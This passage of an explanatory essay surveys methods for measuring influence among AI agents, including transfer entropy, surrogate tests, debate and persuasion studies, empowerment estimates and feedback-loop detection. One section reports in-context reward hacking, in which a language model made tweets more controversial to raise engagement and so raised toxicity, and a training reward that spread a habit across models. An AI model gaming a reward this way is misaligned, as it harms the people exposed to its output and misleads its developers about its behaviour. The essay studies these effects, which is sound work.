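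When Papadopoulos and Psannis put four learners into the social dilemma (middle column), none of these remedies brought false positives down to 5%. In the original social dilemma, each run had one learner facing an opponent that always defected, while the coordination game had four learners. Learners that keep adapting to one another may go on drifting after exploration has levelled off. Once the early rounds were dropped, only 43.7% of the series from the four-learner dilemma looked stationary in a standard test, compared with 95.7% with one learner. Drift can't be the whole explanation, though, because the coordination game had more series that passed the test (56.8%) but also more false positives after the early rounds were dropped.

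Comparing many separate runs at the same round avoids pooling over time. This gave one false positive in 30 tests in the social dilemma and two in 30 in the coordination game, but each test needed 30 to 50 runs.

A method that never found anything would also have no false positives. Dropping the early rounds did find 593 of 600 links between agents that had played together, but those links were fairly strong and ran through a signal that all the players observed. Papadopoulos and Psannis therefore added artificial links to the pairs that had never met. With a chosen probability, the target copied the source's previous move. In the social dilemma with one learner, they detected a link in the following share of 200 pairs:

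| Moves copied | No remedy | Drop the early rounds | Condition on the block | Shuffle within blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 4.5% | 6.5% | 3.0% |
| 2% | 100% | 26.5% | 21.0% | 39.5% |
| 4% | 100% | 48.5% | 58.0% | 82.5% |
| 8% | 100% | 82.0% | 98.0% | 100% |

Without a remedy, the result is the same whether or not a link exists. Shuffling within blocks finds the most real links. Its advantage over conditioning was similar in the coordination game, where it found 89.0% of real links and conditioning found 61.0% when the target copied 4% of moves.

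Shuffling within blocks is less suitable for slow influences. In another test, some agents ignored everything they observed but gradually cooperated less, and the learners playing with them could see the effect on the group. Dropping the early rounds detected this influence in 57.5% of pairs, but shuffling within blocks detected it in only 43.2%, because the surrogates kept the trend that carried the influence. The method also fails if behaviour changes quickly within a block. In artificial sequences with faster drift, false positives rose to 31.75%. An analyst therefore needs some idea of how fast the agents are changing before choosing a block length.

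Even a good estimate of information flow may apply only to the run it came from. Across 100 runs that differed only in their random seed, the mutual information between a learner's observations and actions ranged from 0.000 to 0.918 bits. Someone who treated this flow as a sign of agency could reach opposite conclusions about two copies of the same program.

### Influence in a transcript

Language-model agents usually don't update their weights while they talk, but their conversations can drift too. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) found that the variety of words fell steadily from turn to turn. An analyst who pooled all the turns could therefore mistake this shared trend for influence between models in separate conversations, as in the games.

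*Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, mentioned earlier for its use of a language model as a forecaster, calls its measure semantic transfer entropy. The forecasting model computes the probability of each token in one speaker's message first with all the earlier messages available and then with the other speaker's messages masked. The measure is the average of

log₂ [ p(token | all earlier messages) / p(token | earlier messages without the source's) ]

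A token with a probability of 0.4 in the first case and 0.1 in the second contributes 2 bits.

The paper applied this to 300 dialogues in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity. The flow was 1.70 bits per token from persuader to persuadee and 0.05 bits in the other direction. The flow from the persuader was larger in 98% of the dialogues. This direction is plausible, but the flow doesn't measure how far anyone changed their mind. A question like "Would you like to donate?" makes both "yes" and "no" easier to predict, so a refusal can add as much to the flow as a donation. The flow was lower when persuaders told personal stories or cited their credentials, possibly because these give few clues to the wording of the reply.

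Semantic transfer entropy uses only observational data. Masking a message from the forecasting model doesn't show what the other person would have written if they hadn't received it. The monitoring tool in *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation. It scores influence among language-model agents with a form of conditional transfer entropy, and the paper uses "causal" to mean directed prediction.

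### What agents have in common

AI agents often share much more than two people or two fish do. They may read the same document, follow the same prompt or be copies of the same model. Any of these can be a hidden common cause of their behavior.

Suppose two agents read the same report, and one comments on it a minute before the other. The forecasting model isn't given the report. It assigns a word in the second comment a probability of 0.1 without the first comment and 0.8 with it, which counts as 3 bits of influence. If the analyst also gives the model the report, the probability might be 0.8 with or without the first comment, and the measured influence would then be zero.

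A shared prompt can also make one agent falsely appear to influence others. If an operator tells ten agents to switch topics, the quickest will appear to lead the rest. A shared base model is harder to account for, because an analyst can add a document or prompt to the record but can't easily list the tendencies stored in a network's weights. Copies given the same question are likely to make similar mistakes, and whichever answers first will seem to have misled the others.

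*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* controls for a model's own habits by also having it talk to a copy of itself:

partner's influence = behaviour with the partner − behaviour with a copy of itself

By this measure, Claude Haiku strongly affected its partners' use of bold type, how explicitly they referred to their role as an AI, and the phrases they used to end conversations. Because the researchers chose the partners, the comparison is an intervention. It shows that the choice of partner mattered, but not which message had the effect.

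Agents that interact often don't necessarily influence each other, so a count of replies isn't a reliable measure of influence. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that direct interactions didn't make the agents' posts converge. The study was observational, and a lack of convergence doesn't rule out other kinds of influence.

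### Coordination without conversation

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studied groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents that could not talk to each other. Each agent named a whole number, and the sum had to match a hidden target. After every round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten corrected their guesses in the same way, the group overshot, so the agents had to respond differently from one another.

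One of Riedl's tests for synergy asks whether the group's current error predicts its next error better than the individual guesses do:

S = I(group error now; next group error) − Σ I(one agent's guess now; next group error)

where the sum runs over all the agents. A positive value is evidence that the group as a whole contains predictive information that its members don't contain separately. The test is conservative in one respect, because information that several agents duplicate is subtracted several times.

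Riedl compared the results with two kinds of surrogates, one that shuffled which agent made which guess and one that shifted the agents' series in time. Only about 3.5% of the groups had a p-value below 0.05, which is less than the 5% expected by chance. The evidence for synergy comes from combining all 600 groups, which gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶. A weak effect in many groups could produce this pattern, but so could surrogates whose values are slightly too low. Riedl also found positive values after correcting for bias and removing time trends, which makes a simple shared trend a less likely explanation.

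Riedl also randomly assigned 200 groups to each of three prompts. The first gave plain instructions, the second gave each agent a different persona, and the third gave personas and told agents to think about what the other agents might do. The guesses of three agents, taken together, helped to predict the group's next error only with the third prompt. Their predictive value was close to zero with the other two.

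Because the prompts were assigned at random, the prompt must have caused the change in measured coupling. That doesn't show that any particular agent influenced another. The agents' only channel was the group feedback, and the same instruction may have led them to respond to that feedback in compatible ways. The prompts also didn't produce a significant difference in success rates. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but the combination did, which Riedl and Rosas interpret to mean that groups need both complementary roles and a shared goal.

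### Changing what an agent hears

Two studies from October 2026 intervened directly on the agents' messages or memories. In *Who Convinced Whom?* by Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), three copies of a model answered a question, read one another's answers and reconsidered. In a matched control, each copy reconsidered for the same number of rounds without seeing the others' answers. Copies of one model may well revise their answers in the same way without any contact, and the control separates these changes from persuasion.

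Batra and colleagues also interrupted agents immediately after they had read the other answers. Among Qwen3.5-9B agents that would later change their answer, 65.4% already chose the new answer at that point, compared with 22.3% in the control. Much of the reasoning that these agents went on to write therefore came after the decision, so an analyst who looked for influence in that reasoning would place it too late.

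The researchers then changed the messages and found that the reasoning in a message had more influence than the bare answer. Identical text also had a different effect when they attributed it to the reader instead of another agent. Blocking the reader's attention to the other agents' messages removed nearly all the measured influence in two models but left about a fifth in Qwen, which also carries information forward in recurrent layers. A direct intervention can therefore miss influence that travels by another route.

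Debate also increased the rate at which all three copies agreed on a wrong answer by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points compared with the control. Agreement among agents that have read one another's answers is weaker evidence than the same agreement among agents that worked separately.

Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, asked whose view prevails when different models interact. They mixed eight agents from each of three models in the same family, one large, one medium and one small. Each agent's memory had room for 20 meaningless labels, and the researchers initially filled it with copies of one label assigned to the agent's model. At every step, a randomly chosen agent named a label and another agent added it to its memory.

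In all seven families tested, groups most often settled on the strongest model's label. In games with two models, the stronger one won between 67% and 83% of the time. When three models of similar size from different families played, they won 39%, 36% and 25% of the games, fairly close to the one in three expected by chance. The researchers planted the labels, so a shared document or a common habit could hardly explain why one model's label won so often.

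Transfer entropy might give a very different answer. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that stronger models win because they repeat the majority label in their memory more consistently. In the extreme case, an agent that always names the same label is predictable, so the transfer entropy from it is zero, even if every other agent eventually adopts that label. The games of Papadopoulos and Psannis included players that always cooperated or always defected, and the transfer entropy from them was also zero. Replacing a constant defector with a constant cooperator could still change what the other players learn.

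### Empowerment from a log

Agents also act on files, websites and other surroundings. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimate this kind of influence from recorded behaviour. They define effective empowerment as the average of

I(action now; later state | present state)

where the later state is a random number of steps ahead. Unlike ordinary empowerment, this uses the choices the agent actually makes, so it is an actual flow and not a potential one.

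Counting fails because a text log can describe the same situation in many ways. Song and colleagues instead trained networks to pick out the true later observation from random alternatives, first from the present observation alone and then from the observation and the action together. The difference between the two scores is the estimate of effective empowerment. In text versions of a grid puzzle and the Tower of Hanoi, where the researchers could calculate the true values, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with those values. Agents with higher effective empowerment tended to earn more reward in these games and in web-browsing and tool-use tasks.

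Like other actual flows, effective empowerment is zero for an agent that always takes the same action in a given state, however much it achieves. Song and colleagues gave their agents varying goals, so an agent could need different moves from the same position. But if the record doesn't include the goal, the goal becomes a hidden common cause of the agent's present action and its later position. Suppose an agent presses a dead button on the left before going left, and a dead button on the right before going right. Its choice of button reveals where it will end up, so the press counts as a full bit of influence although it has no effect.

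The problem may be small in the puzzles, where moves with no effect, such as walking into a box, scored much lower than real moves. Researchers could test this by occasionally replacing an agent's action with a random one and comparing what happens next.

### Feedback loops nobody designed

An agent's outputs can become its later inputs without anyone planning it. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) gives an early example. In one experiment, a language model wrote tweets to increase engagement on Twitter. It read its earlier tweets and made new ones more controversial, which raised both engagement and toxicity.

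OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a slower loop that ran through training. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality, which gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. Only 2.5% of responses used this personality, but they contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", nearly 80 times the rate in other responses. OpenAI had also trained its models on model-written answers, many of which contained the same words. Later training could therefore reinforce the habit and spread it beyond the Nerdy personality.

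Directed information offers a test for such loops. Let X be the inputs a system receives and Y its outputs. The test looks for backward directed information above zero:

Σᵢ I(Yⁱ⁻¹; Xᵢ | Xⁱ⁻¹) > 0

This is the backward term in the conservation law, the information that past outputs add about each new input.

Suppose a shop's assistant randomly recommends tea or coffee each day. On nine days out of ten, the next day's customers mostly ask for the recommended drink. On the remaining days, they mostly ask for the other one. The recommendations provide 0.53 bits per step about what customers ask for, as much as in the example of the clerk who got one coin toss in ten wrong. Here, that amount is the backward directed information.

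A weak loop is much harder to detect than one this strong. If only one output in a hundred returned as an input and all other inputs were coin tosses, the flow would be about 0.00007 bits. Using one step of history, an analyst would need about 50,000 steps of data for an even chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level.

### A schedule that looks like a loop

Now suppose that customers ignore the assistant. Each morning the manager tosses a coin to choose a drink and uses a hidden prompt to make the assistant recommend it. That evening the shop puts up posters for the same drink, and on nine days out of ten the next day's customers ask for it. The coin toss is now a common cause of the recommendations and the requests, but the log of both has the same statistics as before, and the backward directed information is again 0.53 bits.

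Even a perfectly regular schedule can cause this mistake if the analyst uses too little history. If the shop alternates between tea and coffee, the last day's requests predict the next day's with slight errors, and the last recommendation predicts them better. With one step of history, the apparent flow is 0.21 bits. A long history of requests would reveal the alternation and bring the flow close to zero.

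Altering the assistant's output on ten randomly chosen days would almost always show which of the two explanations is right. On those days, the assistant would recommend the opposite of what the prompt calls for, while the posters stay the same. If customers respond to the assistant, their requests will match the altered recommendation nine times in ten, compared with one time in ten if they respond to the posters.

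Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, developed this idea for systems that publish numerical predictions. They imagine a search engine that prominently displays pages it classifies as news. The prominence attracts more clicks, which the system counts as further evidence that the pages are news. Successive predictions are almost always correlated even without such a loop, so correlation can't reveal one. Switching the system off might reveal the loop, but other software often depends on the system.

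Wager and colleagues instead add a little random noise to each published prediction and check whether later predictions respond to it. In the simplest case,

next prediction = prediction without feedback + β × published prediction

where β is the strength of the loop. An analyst can estimate β by regressing the next prediction on the noise. The noise has no connection with trends or schedules, so it can affect the next prediction only through a loop. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) relates it to an instrumental variable, which is an outside source of variation that can affect a result only through the cause under study.

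Less noise disturbs users less but requires more data. If the noise has a standard deviation one tenth that of the natural variation in predictions, about 40,000 predictions are needed for a β of 0.1 to be two standard errors above zero. If today's prediction already explains 90% of the variation in tomorrow's, adjusting for it reduces the number needed to about 4,000. Wager and colleagues also extended the method to loops whose strength varies with the size of the prediction, and ran a pilot study on a live search-engine system.

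### Randomness that is already there

Language models often choose their tokens partly at random, which provides some of this noise without any intervention. Suppose the log contains everything a model read, including its prompt and any stored memory. The log in the shop was misleading because it left out the manager's prompt. With a complete log, outputs from the same input can differ only because of the random choice of tokens. No outside schedule controls that choice, so if the choice helps to predict a later input, the output must have affected that input.

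Such a test would be hard to carry out because an agent rarely reads the same text twice. The analyst would need another model to forecast the next input, as in semantic transfer entropy, and errors in its forecasts could be mistaken for a weak loop. Like other tests based on actual flows, the test would also miss every loop around a deterministic system, such as a model that always picks the most likely token. Adding noise to the outputs would make such a loop visible.

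Neither method suits a loop like the one behind the goblins, because each turn involved a new round of training, so the record contains only a few steps and a rising trend. OpenAI found the cause by comparing how the reward scored answers with and without the creature words, and by searching the training data. By then GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it used the words even more often than GPT-5.4.

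OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the words out of the training data, so a later decline would not show how much of the habit had come from the reward and how much from reused outputs. OpenAI could separate the two effects by training two otherwise identical models, one with the reused outputs and one without.
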